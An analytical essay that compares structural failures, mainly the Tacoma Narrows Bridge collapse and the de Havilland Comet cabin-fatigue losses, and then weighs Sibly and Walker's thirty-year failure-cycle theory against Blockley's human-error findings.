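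The mathematicians Arioli and Gazzola, in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, argue that the cause lay entirely in the structure. They modelled the bridge without wind and started it moving up and down. Small motions continued unchanged, but when the motion was large enough, a slight twist suddenly grew by taking energy from the vertical motion. This happens because the cables' resistance is not proportional to how far they move. Arioli and Gazzola found that waves about 4 metres high could trigger this growth, and reported that waves of this size occurred on the day of the collapse. They also noted that supporters of the different wind theories reject one another's accounts.

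However, Farquharson recorded a movement of only 3 feet (less than 1 metre) just before the twisting began. Song and colleagues tested the idea by adding wind to a model based on later work by Arioli and Gazzola. Their simulated bridge started at rest, began to bounce and then changed to twisting about once every five seconds, as the real one had. When the change began, the bouncing had only about 1 per cent of the energy that the purely structural explanation requires. The motion stopped growing when the researchers switched off the wind partway through, and the deck still began to twist when they prevented it from moving up and down.

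These results are strong evidence that wind drove the twisting and that it did not require large waves. The simulation is less informative about the timing. It predicts flutter at wind speeds above about 20 miles per hour, but the real bridge had survived stronger winds without twisting. Song and colleagues left out the structure's damping and the ties at midspan, either of which might have prevented flutter. This fits well with the inquiry's explanation, since the ties would have helped hold the deck steady until the band slipped.

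### The 1941 inquiry

The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate, Ammann, Glenn Woodruff and Theodore von Kármán, an authority on aerodynamics. They published their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, in March 1941. In conclusions reprinted by STRUCTURE magazine, they found that the materials and workmanship were excellent and that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces "usually considered in the design of similar structures". They concluded that it failed because wind made it oscillate, and its extreme flexibility and poor ability to absorb energy allowed the oscillations to grow. They doubted that any of the attempted remedies could have made up for this flexibility, and found some evidence that Farquharson's fairings would have made the twisting worse.

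The report found that Moisseiff had followed accepted practice and did not blame him. It judged the practice inadequate because tests for stiffness under static loads do not necessarily apply to motion. Engineers had not realised that the forces that had wrecked much shorter and lighter bridges could affect one this large. A separate inquiry for the state, quoted in *Physics for Scientists and Engineers*, agreed that the bridge's proportions were so unusual that "forces heretofore not considered became dominant".

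Like two of the Tay Bridge investigators, Ammann was judging ideas he had endorsed himself. He had designed the George Washington and Bronx-Whitestone bridges with the same theory, and had often worked with Moisseiff. He later wrote that structures entering "new fields of magnitude" raise problems that neither theory nor experience can solve, and that people must accept some failures in order to progress. But the Tacoma bridge was smaller than his own George Washington Bridge, and the record of nineteenth-century collapses provided relevant experience. Eldridge, who had defended the bridge's safety while it stood, now blamed only the designers.

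The collapse is well explained by extrapolation of the empirical rule that a large suspension bridge strong and stiff enough for static loads would also be safe in wind. Deflection theory was correct for static loads, which were all it was meant to address. Engineers had tested the empirical rule on much heavier or wider bridges and did not realise that it depended on weight and damping. Moisseiff reduced both more than anyone before him. Unlike the designers of the Quebec Bridge, he also had a historical record that should have made him doubt the rule, and his bridge moved visibly for months before it fell.

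### The replacement bridge and wind-tunnel testing

The new bridge opened in October 1950 on the original piers. Its trusses are 33 feet deep, or about 1/85 of the span, and open steel gratings in the road let air pass through. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* notes that it also has hydraulic dampers and otherwise resembles Eldridge's original proposal. Engineers at the University of Washington tested the design in a wind tunnel before construction. A federal advisory board coordinated wider research on suspension bridges and wind, publishing reports between 1943 and 1949.

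In wind-tunnel tests during the 1950s, a model of the older Golden Gate Bridge's deck also tended to twist violently. Engineers added horizontal bracing in about 1955, but Scanlan still considered the bridge's stability only marginally acceptable in 2002.

In 1971, Scanlan and his student Tomko published a method that engineers now use widely. They moved a model of a short section of bridge deck in a wind tunnel and measured how the force of the air changed with the deck's position and speed. Engineers put these measurements into equations for the whole bridge and calculate the wind speed at which flutter would begin. They can therefore test the shape of a new deck before building it, instead of assuming that it will behave like earlier ones.

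Engineers also extrapolate when they apply wind-tunnel results from small models to real bridges. The Reynolds number, a dimensionless quantity used to describe how airflow changes with size, is far lower for a model than for a real bridge. Engineers usually assume that this doesn't matter for decks with sharp edges, because the air separates from the surface at the edges at any scale. Scanlan called this assumption "mostly unverified". Song and colleagues also relied on it in their simulation, where the Reynolds number was about 300 times too low.

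## Metal fatigue in the de Havilland Comet

De Havilland tested the cabin of its Comet to higher pressures than the rules of the time required, but its most important fatigue test gave a misleading result. The Comet entered passenger service with the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on 2 May 1952, the first jet airliner to do so. Within two years, three Comets had broken up in the air, one in a violent thunderstorm. The main source on the other two losses is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), by the judge Lord Cohen and three technical assessors.

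### Cabin pressure at 35,000 feet

To carry a worthwhile payload over a useful distance, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. At 40,000 feet, its cabin held air at the pressure found at 8,000 feet. This produced a net outward pressure of 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 per cent more than in other airliners. Each flight applied and removed this load once, and the structure that carried it had to be as light as possible.

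The bursting rule for boilers gives a rough idea of the stress. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reports that the fuselage was 10 feet 3 inches across and that its aluminium-alloy skin was mostly 0.028 inches thick, and 0.036 inches alongside the windows. At a cabin pressure of 8.25 pounds per square inch, the rule gives a stress of 8.25 × 123 / (2 × 0.028), or about 18,100 pounds per square inch, in the thin skin and 14,100 in the thicker skin. The alloy broke at about 65,000, so the factor of safety against bursting in a single flight was 3.6 or more. But the rule assumes an unbroken cylinder, and the Comet's cabin had windows, doors and hatches cut into it.

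### The proof-test assumption

British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent stretching, and twice its working pressure without breaking. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times the working pressure. It also built two test sections, 26 and 24 feet long, and proof-tested them at twice the working pressure.

The company did this partly because windows and doors had blown out of earlier aircraft. It also believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board, which set the standards for British airliners, agreed.

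The belief had some basis, because a metal part generally survives more loadings when the repeated stress is a smaller fraction of the stress that would break it at once. If a cabin can hold twice its working pressure, an ordinary flight seems to use no more than half its strength. De Havilland calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, or 43 per cent of the alloy's strength, and expected the cabin to last about 10,000 flights.

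Steel can usually bear stress below a certain level any number of times, but aluminium alloys generally cannot. Passing a proof test therefore could not show how many flights an aluminium cabin would last.

The test also showed little about the most highly stressed points. When the pressure doubles, the metal there can stretch permanently and shift some of its load to the metal around it, so the cabin can pass even if the stress there on an ordinary flight is well over half the breaking stress.

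By 1951, aircraft engineers had learned that gusts could cause fatigue in wings, and de Havilland was testing the Comet's wing for it. Cabin fatigue became a concern only in mid-1952. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed that a cabin should withstand 15,000 applications of 1.25 times its working pressure. De Havilland began repeatedly pressurising its front test section in July, when no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights. By September the section had withstood 18,000 applications of the working pressure, and then a fatigue crack at a window corner ended the test. The company concluded that the cabin was safe by a wide margin.

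### The losses of January and April 1954

On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP, known as Yoke Peter, left Rome for London. About twenty minutes later, at around 27,000 feet, its radio cut out in the middle of a message to another aircraft. The Comet fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard.

BOAC stopped its Comet flights, and a committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board looked for possible causes. Its members thought fire was the most likely. They also considered fatigue, but mainly in the wings, because a cabin's load changes much less often than a wing's. De Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 pressurisations had removed any doubt about the cabin. Engineers made many modifications, but only those to the wing were aimed at fatigue. Lord Brabazon, the Board's chairman, wrote that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination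 has suggested", and flights resumed on 23 March.

On 8 April, G-ALYY, or Yoke Yoke, crashed near Naples on its way from Rome to Cairo, killing 21 people. Like Yoke Peter, it was near the top of its climb. The government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness four days later.

A Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta in May 1953. An Indian inquiry blamed the storm, and Cohen saw no good reason to disagree. He also found nobody at fault for letting the Comets fly again after Elba, since airlines did not normally ground a whole type because of one unexplained accident. But the misleading fatigue test had contributed to the decision to resume flights by drawing attention away from the cabin.

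### The water tank at Farnborough

Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided on 18 April to test a complete cabin. His staff used G-ALYU (Yoke Uncle), another Comet from BOAC's fleet. The newsreel *Testing the Comet* (1954) describes a 112-foot steel tank that was built around the aircraft and held 200,000 gallons of water.

The engineers filled both the cabin and the tank with water, then pumped more into the cabin to raise its pressure. With compressed air, a failure would have been like a 500-pound bomb exploding and would have destroyed the evidence. Water barely compresses, so the pressure drops almost as soon as the metal splits. The water outside supported the weight of the water inside, which would otherwise have distorted the fuselage. Hydraulic rams flexed the wings to imitate gusts. Withey (2019), in *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*,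 notes that the engineers could simulate a two-hour flight in five minutes. After about every thousand simulated flights, they raised the pressure to 11 pounds per square inch, one and a third times the working pressure.

Yoke Uncle had made 1,230 pressurised flights before the test. After another 1,830 in the tank, 3,060 in all, the cabin split at the corner of an escape hatch near the front. (Two captions in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report give 3,057.) The cabin split during a test at 11 pounds, but the crack would have spread after a few more ordinary flights. Algae in the water had stained the metal, which showed that the crack had been open for several pressurisations. The tank did not reproduce vibration or the loads of take-off and landing, so Percy Walker, head of the Establishment's structures department, suggested that 3,060 flights in the test might equal about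 2,500 in service.

Yoke Peter had made only 1,290 pressurised flights when it was lost, and Yoke Yoke had made 900. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought it improbable that both would fail so early if 3,000 flights was a fair average, but he could not suggest another cause. Walker was less surprised because, in his experience, the lives of supposedly identical structures under high stress could differ by a factor of at least nine, and the lives of the three Comets differed by a factor of just over three.

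The wreckage of Yoke Peter provided more direct evidence. Paint marks and scratches on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had struck them while the wings were still whole, so the cabin had failed first. In August 1954 an Italian fishing boat recovered a piece of the cabin roof containing two small windows for radio aerials. The roof had split along the top through the corners of these windows. The split probably began at the edge of a bolt hole, where investigators found signs of fatigue.

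Yoke Yoke lay in more than 3,000 feet of water, too deep for salvage. The court could therefore say only that fatigue was a possible cause of its loss.

### Why the 1953 specimen lasted so long

The front test section lasted much longer than any of the three aircraft.

| Cabin | Pressurised flights or equivalent | Life of 1953 specimen ÷ this life |
|---|---|---|
| Yoke Yoke, lost near Naples | 900 | 20 |
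| Yoke Peter, lost near Elba | 1,290 | 14 |
| Yoke Uncle, failed in the tank | 3,060 | 5.9 |
| Front test section, 1953 | 18,000 | 1 |

Hall suggested that de Havilland had accidentally strengthened its specimen. Before the fatigue test, the company had used the same section for proof tests, including two at twice the working pressure. Those tests had permanently stretched the metal at the most highly stressed points.

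A simplified calculation shows why that helped. The Farnborough engineers estimated that the highest stress at a window corner was 43,000 pounds per square inch at the working pressure. Atkinson and his colleagues quote a specification under which the alloy starts to stretch permanently at roughly 45,000. The calculation assumes that the metal at the corner can never carry more stress than that.

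- At twice the working pressure, the stress would be 86,000 if the metal behaved elastically. Instead the metal at the corner stretches and carries only 45,000, and the metal around it takes the rest.
- When the pressure is released, the surrounding metal springs back and squeezes the stretched part. The stress there falls by 86,000, from 45,000 to −41,000, where the minus sign means compression.
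- On the next ordinary flight, the stress rises by 43,000, which brings it to only 2,000.

A crack grows mainly when tension pulls it open, so the proof test greatly slows its growth. Real metal gets stronger as it stretches, so the effect is smaller than this calculation suggests. The same calculation for a test at 11 pounds per square inch gives a stress of about 31,000 on the next flight.

| Highest earlier pressure | Stress left after release (lb/sq in) | Highest stress on an ordinary flight (lb/sq in) |
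|---|---|---|
| Working pressure only | 0 | 43,000 |
| One and a third times working pressure | −12,000 | 31,000 |
| Twice working pressure | −41,000 | 2,000 |

Yoke Uncle had never been pressurised above 11 pounds, so it had much less of this protection than the 1953 specimen. Both lost aircraft had passed tests at 11 pounds in the two months or so before they crashed. Yoke Peter had flown 3,207 hours by the time of its test, 87 per cent of its eventual total. In later tests, Atkinson and colleagues found that a typical crack was about a quarter of an inch long when 90 per cent of its life was over. Yoke Peter's crack was therefore probably too short to burst the cabin during the proving test.

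The specimen differed from a real aircraft in other ways too. It was only the front of a cabin and had fewer windows than a complete one. The stiff wall that closed it off was fairly near the windows and could have changed the stresses around them.

Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, knew that the earlier overloading might have extended the specimen's life. He thought that 18,000 pressurisations left enough margin anyway, and the court considered this reasonable at the time. That number was far more than the 800 flights the busiest Comet had made, but less than double the intended life of 10,000. If cabin lives can differ by a factor of nine, one cabin might last 18,000 flights and another of the same design only 2,000. The Air Registration Board had proposed testing at one and a quarter times the working pressure to allow for such differences. De Havilland exceeded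 the proposed number of pressurisations but did not use the higher pressure.

### Square windows and rivet holes

The Comet's windows were rectangles with rounded corners, though popular accounts often blame square windows for the accidents. Jack Roper, writing for *Aerospace Testing International*, attributes the loss of Yoke Peter to stress at "square, incorrectly riveted window-corners". The window corners had a radius of 3 inches, and those of the escape hatches had a radius of 4 inches. The average skin stress was about 20 per cent higher at the window corners than at the hatch corners, and the tighter curve may explain some of the difference. But Yoke Peter probably failed from an aerial window in the roof, and Yoke Uncle from an escape hatch.

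Atkinson's team tested another Comet, G-ALYR, through 11,319 pressurisations and found fatigue cracks at sixteen corners of windows and hatches. The stress was highest at the very edge of each opening, but all the cracks began at countersunk rivet holes, which are widened at the surface so that the rivet heads lie flush. The rivets helped attach a frame that reinforced the opening. The stress in the skin around the outer row of holes was only about 20,000 pounds per square inch, but a hole could raise it locally to perhaps three times that.

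Rounder windows did not eliminate the problem. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows a later model with rounded windows that also cracked from its rivet holes in fatigue tests.

Manufacturing defects probably helped start the cracks. Withey (1997), in *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I*, estimated that the crack in Yoke Peter grew from a flaw about a tenth of a millimetre across, a size consistent with the manufacturing methods of the time. In his 2019 lecture, he described a microscope study of a replica of the broken surface, which showed a defect reaching about 1.5 millimetres from the bolt hole.

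He also calculated how fast the crack would have grown, using a law that engineers developed after the accidents:

growth per flight = *C*(*S*√(π*a*))^*m*.

Here *a* is the crack length, *S* is the change in stress on each flight, and *C* and *m* are constants that depend on the alloy. From the Farnborough tests, he found that *m* was about 5 for the Comet's skin. A crack of a given length therefore grows 1.5⁵, or 7.6, times as fast if the stress is 50 per cent higher.

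Withey calculated a life of 1,272 flights for Yoke Peter, whose actual life was 1,290. The method is probably less accurate than this agreement suggests, because his two estimates of the size of the original flaw differ by a factor of fifteen. The calculation still shows that fatigue from a small defect could have destroyed the aircraft as early as it did.

The court put more weight on the general level of stress than on any particular flaw. Alfred Murphy, a metallurgist who gave evidence, said that a lightly stressed skin could tolerate the small imperfections that factories always produce, but a highly stressed one would need almost perfect workmanship. De Havilland had drilled small holes at the ends of some manufacturing cracks to stop them spreading. This repair would have been acceptable if the stresses had been as low as the company believed.

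### Was fatigue already known?

Engineers had studied metal fatigue for about a century, and it had already appeared in fiction. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner.

Most of what engineers knew about fatigue came from parts such as engine components, which operate at low stress because they must survive millions of loadings. Failures after a few thousand loadings at high stress were rare because almost nobody designed parts to work that way. A cabin that took one main load per flight therefore seemed to be in little danger. De Havilland knew about fatigue but underestimated how quickly it could develop at the stresses in the Comet's skin.

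The company could have measured those stresses more closely. Its figure of 28,000 pounds per square inch was an average over two or three inches of skin near a window corner, so it was compatible with Farnborough's peak of 43,000 but did not show the highest stress. Strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, were already available, and Hall used existing theory to show that a peak above 40,000 was plausible. De Havilland had preferred to test real sections because it did not trust such calculations. The court recommended wider use of both methods but accepted that the company had followed good practice for its time.

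That verdict seems fair for the original design but generous for the decisions of 1953. By then, de Havilland was investigating cabin fatigue directly, and its chief structural engineer knew that overloading could distort the result. Testing a new section that had never been overloaded would have avoided the problem.

Extrapolation is a good explanation for the loss of Yoke Peter, and probably of Yoke Yoke. The empirical rule was that a cabin strong enough to hold twice its working pressure would also last long enough. Cohen wrote that the designers were "going outside the range of previous experience". They recognised this, which is why they tested so much. But they checked the rule on a specimen that a proof test had already changed, then applied the result to aircraft that had never had such a test.

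### Full-scale fatigue testing and fail-safe design

The Air Registration Board decided to require manufacturers to provide at least two airframes of each new prototype, one to test for strength and the other for fatigue. It also required tank tests of complete pressure cabins, at least until engineers understood fatigue better. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that one witness advised testing about six copies of each part likely to crack, as well as a whole aircraft. Testing several copies of a part shows how much its fatigue life varies, while testing the whole aircraft can reveal cracks in places nobody suspected.

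De Havilland promised to thicken the skin of the pressure cabin and redesign its windows and other openings to lower the stress enough that rivet holes and accidental cracks would no longer be dangerous.

Fatigue tests on a complete fuselage can still overestimate its life if the loads are too simple. In the G-ALYR test, the engineers applied only cabin pressure, without the wing loads they had used on Yoke Uncle. The first failure came after about twice as many cycles as on Yoke Uncle, and the cracks grew about a quarter as fast. Atkinson and his colleagues concluded that an accurate fatigue test should reproduce flight and landing loads as closely as possible, and that engineers should allow for whatever the test leaves out.

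The accidents also drew attention to fail-safe design, in which the rest of a structure can carry the load after one part cracks, so that inspectors have time to find the damage. Wanhill, Molent and Barter list fail-safe design among the Comet's main influences on aircraft engineering. The original Comet gave inspectors little time. At one window of G-ALYR, a crack was a fifth of an inch long when the engineers first saw it, and 794 pressurisations later it was close to bursting the cabin. A crack in Yoke Uncle had grown two to six times as fast as those in G-ALYR, which would reduce the time to about 130 to 400 flights. The engineers had also removed the paint to make cracks easier to see.

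Some cracks slowed down when they reached one of the hoop-shaped frames inside the skin. A frame held only by bolts made no difference. Where rivets also joined the frame to the skin, cracks that ran into a rivet hole stopped for a time, in one case for more than 1,800 pressurisations, even though the cracks at the window corners had started at rivet holes.

A redesigned Comet began scheduled flights across the Atlantic on 4 October 1958.

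## What the five failures share, and how much they prove

In all five cases, engineers relied on a rule or theory that left something out, and the omission did little harm until conditions changed.

| | Steam boilers | Tay Bridge | Quebec Bridge | Tacoma Narrows Bridge | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or theory | Customary plate thickness; length does not weaken a flue | Wind needs no special allowance | Column formula based on *L*/*r* | A large suspension bridge that is safe under static loads is safe in wind | A cabin that holds twice its working pressure will not fail from fatigue |
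| Tested range | Low steam pressure | Advice for girders up to 200 feet and for a 1,600-foot span | Smaller columns | Heavier or wider bridges | One test section, already stretched by overloading |
| What changed | Higher pressure, long flues | Longer spans on narrow piers | Much larger columns | A narrow, shallow, light deck | Higher cabin pressure, repeated every flight |
| Omitted effect | Buckling of flues | Strong gusts pushing the piers sideways | Sideways force on the latticing | Flutter | Early fatigue at bolt and rivet holes |
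| Warnings | Long flues lost their shape | Rattling ties | Bending ribs | Earlier collapses, a bouncing deck | A crack in the test section, the loss near Elba |
| Rival explanation | Low water, negligence | Neglect of a known load, bad castings | Faulty calculation, poor organisation | A slipped cable band | Manufacturing flaws |
| Remedy | Stiffening rings, inspection, a boiler code | A fixed wind pressure for design | Column tests, a stronger bridge | Deep open trusses, wind tunnels | Fatigue tests on whole airframes |

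### How a minor effect becomes decisive

After examining 143 accidents, Paul Sibly and his doctoral supervisor, A. C. Walker, proposed a general explanation for failures like these in 1977. *The 30 year failure cycle* (Brady, 2013) summarises their argument. In the early examples of a structural form, some effect is small enough for designers to ignore safely. As the structures get larger, this effect grows faster than the others until it determines whether the structure stands, as the weight of the wooden rods did in the first section. The designer provides all the strength that accepted practice requires, but makes what Sibly and Walker called the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

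Boiler flues fit this account very well. By Fairbairn's formula, the flues and shell of his example boiler were equally strong at a length of about 8½ feet. In a shorter boiler the shell would fail first, so boilermakers were right to think the flues stronger. In longer boilers the flues were weaker, but low steam pressure had hidden the problem, because at 8 pounds even a 30-foot flue had a factor of safety of about 11.

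Tacoma Narrows also fits if "scale" includes slenderness and lightness as well as span. Brady reports that Sibly and Walker found signs of the new behaviour in several earlier bridges, from slight undulations in the Golden Gate to "potentially destructive oscillations" in the Thousand Islands Bridge. However, wind had become a minor danger only because of precautions like Roebling's, which his successors removed.

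The Quebec Bridge is a less straightforward example. Latticing that was ample in a small column could be too weak in an enormous one, as the theory predicts. But Blockley (1980), in *The Nature of Structural Design and Safety*, reports that Sibly and Walker compared the failed chord with those of five other very large American bridges and found that it had less latticing and fewer rivets for its size. Szlapka had devised his own equation for the latticing rather than simply enlarging existing practice, and it called for far too little. With his method, choosing a different empirical column formula could change the answer tenfold. Copying the proportions of the other bridges would have produced a stronger chord, though perhaps not a strong enough one.

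The Tay Bridge fits this pattern least well. Henry Petroski notes in American Scientist (2004) that none of its spans was longer than engineers had built before. Wind was a familiar load, and other engineers allowed much more for it than Bouch did. Blockley compares Bouch with Thomas Telford, who had gone further beyond the experience of his time when he built the Menai suspension bridge fifty years earlier. Telford had uncertain materials and hardly any theory, but he took great care over every detail and dealt with the vibration that appeared when the bridge opened. Bouch had adequate methods of calculation but little information about wind, and he chose the lowest figure he could justify.

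The mechanism fits the Comet's cabin if stress replaces size, since a crack grows more than seven times as fast when the stress rises by half. But the Comet does not match Sibly and Walker's account, in which a perhaps complacent designer, after a period of success, "simply extended the design method once too often". It was the first jet airliner, so there was no such period, and de Havilland tested it more than the rules required.

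### Different kinds of missing knowledge

Blockley, a structural engineer at the University of Bristol, distinguishes failures that existing technology could not have explained properly from failures that it could have explained but the designer overlooked. Flue collapse before Fairbairn's experiments belongs in the first group, while the Tay collapse mostly belongs in the second because safer wind figures were available. Blockley places Tacoma in the first group, but notes that the missing information sometimes exists in another discipline, as the theory of flutter did among aircraft engineers.

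A lack of theory was not always the problem. Deflection theory was accurate enough to let designers remove steel that static loads did not require, but that steel had also been protecting bridges against wind. A better theory of one failure mode can therefore increase the danger from another if designers use it to remove material that protected against both.

De Havilland had a different problem. It was looking for the right failure mode, but its test specimen had been overloaded, and a longer test would not have corrected the resulting error.

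### The thirty-year pattern

Sibly and Walker also noticed that the major failures in their study had occurred at roughly equal intervals.

| Year | Bridge | Type | Main failure | Years since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Girders buckled sideways | – |
| 1879 | Tay | Iron girders on iron piers | Bracing of the piers broke | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec | Steel cantilever | Compression members buckled | 28 |
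| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows | Suspension bridge | Deck twisted in the wind | 33 |
| 1970 | Milford Haven and West Gate | Steel box girders | Plates buckled | 30 |

The Dee Bridge carried the Chester and Holyhead Railway. Petroski explains in American Scientist that foundries did not usually cast beams longer than about 30 feet, so engineers joined several end to end and added wrought-iron ties as a safeguard. The Dee Bridge, at almost 100 feet, was the longest of this type. The government inspector disliked the arrangement but passed it in 1846, virtually admitting that he did so because so many similar bridges seemed successful. The bridge collapsed the next year, just after its roadbed received a load of gravel. The ties had added compression and bending to the beams instead of reserve strength.

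A box girder is a hollow beam made of steel plates. The Milford Haven Bridge in Wales collapsed during construction and killed four workers. *Structural design failures*, from the Institution of Engineers in Scotland, attributes the collapse mainly to the buckling of a diaphragm, a plate inside the box, above one of the piers. The design code had no rules for an important part of the bridge's behaviour. At the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne the same year, workers placed heavy weights on the steelwork, which made a plate buckle. They removed some of the bolts to correct the fit, and the span fell within about an hour. Blockley thought poor working relationships and organisation contributed as much as the technical problems.

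The regular spacing seems unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose that the first and last dates are fixed 123 years apart and the three between them fall at random. The chance that every interval is at least 28 years is

(1 − 4 × 28/123)³ ≈ 0.0007,

or about 1 in 1,400. But this calculation assumes that there were only five failures to consider. With 143 accidents to choose from, it would be easy to find five that were evenly spaced.

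Sibly chose his bridges for a thesis on failures caused by "the extrapolation of existing design or construction procedures to fit new situations", and noticed the timing only later. But whether a failure belongs in this category is often a matter of judgement. The King Street Bridge in Melbourne cracked under a lorry in 1962 after its builders used a high-tensile steel that was new to Australia. One could reasonably call that extrapolation too, and including it would break the pattern in the dates.

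Sibly and Walker offered the timing only as "a point for discussion". They suggested that thirty years might be long enough for a communication gap to open between generations of engineers, leaving younger ones unaware of the limits of the methods they had inherited. This could explain how engineers forgot Roebling's reasons for stiffening his bridges. It explains the Quebec collapse less well, because that bridge fell only 17 years after the completion of the Forth Bridge, whose success had made cantilevers popular. It also does not explain why one type of bridge should fail thirty years after a different type. Petroski compares the pattern with the literary scholar Franco Moretti's finding that types of novel rise and decline over about thirty years, but he acknowledges that neither cycle has a good explanation.

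### The forecast of a failure around 2000

In 1993 Petroski extended the pattern and suggested that a major bridge might fail around 2000. He thought it would most likely be a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run directly from the towers to the deck. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, a report from the time, told readers in Alaska that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail somewhere in the world. It added that their own, completed in 1971, was almost certainly safe because it was an early and probably conservative design.

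Petroski had good reasons for concern. He later recounted in his AISC article that engineers first intended cable-stayed bridges for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s the spans were approaching 3,000 feet. The cables often vibrated unexpectedly in the wind, particularly when it rained. At the Dong Ting Lake Bridge in China, ten-inch-thick cables swung from side to side by as much as four feet.

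By late 2004, however, no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically. Engineers had fitted dampers and tied cables together on many of these bridges, which may have prevented a collapse. Blockley had pointed out that a forecast of failure can make people more careful and so make the failure less likely. That may have happened here, but the same excuse could be made for any forecast of disaster that turns out to be wrong.

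Petroski suggested that two footbridges had fulfilled the prediction instead. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris swayed on its opening day in 1999, although its builders had tested it with 150 people dancing, and London's Millennium Bridge closed in June 2000. The sideways push of walking repeats once every two steps, and both bridges naturally swayed at close to this rate. When the bridges began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which increased the sway.

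These footbridges are good examples of Sibly and Walker's mechanism. An arch and a shallow suspension bridge had the same problem because their designers had both assumed that the sideways force of walking did not matter. This force had already made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway under a crowd in 1975, and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987, but footbridge designers generally regarded these as oddities.

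Counting the Millennium Bridge still does not make the forecast correct, because Petroski had named a different type of bridge and neither footbridge collapsed. If a bridge that sways enough to need new dampers counts as a major failure, then so do many of the cable-stayed bridges of the 1990s and several suspension bridges of the 1930s, which would be far too many failures for a thirty-year cycle.

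Petroski was unsure what to count. In 2006 he wrote that the Millennium Bridge might have continued the pattern, but that a cable-stayed bridge could still be next. After a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that the date "might still be in the range". Brady reports that Petroski later excluded this bridge because it failed from undersized gusset plates, which connect its members, and not from a new type of behaviour. His forecast is very hard to get wrong because several types of bridge might satisfy it, with or without a collapse, at any time over eight years.

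A large cable-stayed bridge in Genoa partly collapsed in August 2018, about fifty years after it was built. *Very High Cycle Corrosion Fatigue Study of the Collapsed Polcevera Bridge, Italy* examines it as a case of corrosion and fatigue made worse by poor maintenance. The bridge failed because of age, not because designers were pushing cable-stayed bridges to longer spans. Petroski expected the next real test of the pattern around 2030.

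### Structures that left the tested range and stood

A list of disasters cannot show how dangerous extrapolation is, because it omits the structures that went beyond earlier experience and survived. Suppose two countries each have a thousand bridges and ten collapses, all of bridges that went beyond earlier experience. Extrapolation would be more dangerous in the country that had built fewer such bridges.

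| | Bridges beyond the tested range | Collapses | Bridges within it | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 200 | 8 (4%) | 800 | 2 (0.25%) |
| Second country | 900 | 8 (0.9%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |

In each country, extrapolation preceded eight of the ten collapses. But bridges beyond the tested range were sixteen times as likely to collapse as the rest in the first country, and less likely to collapse than the rest in the second. Someone who studied only the collapses could not detect this difference.

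The George Washington Bridge is the best-known success missing from these five failures. Petroski writes in *Success Through Failure* that it almost doubled the record span in 1931, and it still stands. Comparing it with other large bridges shows that the increase in span alone is a poor guide to whether a bridge will fail.

| Bridge | Main span (ft) | Compared with the longest earlier span of its type | Result |
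|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, first bridge | 1,800 | About 5% longer | Fell during construction |
| Quebec, replacement | 1,800 | About 5% longer | Stands |
| George Washington | 3,500 | Almost twice as long | Stands |
| Golden Gate | 4,200 | 20% longer | Stands |
| Tacoma Narrows | 2,800 | One-third shorter | Fell after four months |

The designers of the George Washington Bridge relied on its weight to limit movement under traffic, and the weight also protected it from the wind. A structure can therefore survive extrapolation for a reason its designers did not fully consider. Other engineers may then copy the design without the feature that made it safe. The reviewers at Tacoma did this when they cited the George Washington Bridge as evidence that a much lighter bridge needed no trusses.

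Some designers also prepared for being wrong. After the Dee collapse, Robert Stephenson completed the Britannia Bridge, where trains ran through large iron tubes. He made its towers tall enough to support extra chains in case the tubes sagged too much. Petroski notes that the tubes barely bent under a line of locomotives, so the builders never needed the chains.

Of the five cases, only the steamboat figures cover enough safe use to calculate a failure rate, and the risk per mile fell while steam pressures rose. A count of failures can mislead even when it looks complete. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* discusses an American database in which New York had a high number of failures, probably because the state ran the database and reported its own failures more diligently. The database also shows almost twice as many failures in 1993 as in any other year, but that was the year of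 the great Mississippi and Missouri floods, so the peak is not evidence that a generation of designers had grown overconfident.

### Human error in 23 accidents

Blockley's study of 23 major accidents, first published in *Analysis of Structural Failures* (1977), points to a different main cause. The accidents included the Tay, Quebec and Tacoma collapses. For each accident, he assessed 24 statements, for example that the designers had enough experience or that the materials were well tested. He scored each statement from 0.2 to 1 on how doubtful it was and on how much it mattered to the accident. He multiplied the two scores and added up each statement's results across all 23 accidents, so the highest possible total was 23. His book gives these totals, among others.

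| Rank | Factor | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design error | 15.48 |
| 2 | Construction error | 11.88 |
| 3 | Contractor's staff and site control | 11.76 |
| 4 | Designer's site staff | 11.68 |
| 5 | Too little research information | 10.88 |
| 6 | Inadequate model for calculation | 10.68 |
| 8 | New structural behaviour | 6.52 |
| 13 | Step change in structural form | 5.00 |

Blockley concluded that human error was the dominant reason for these failures. The two factors closest to Sibly and Walker's explanation ranked only eighth and thirteenth.

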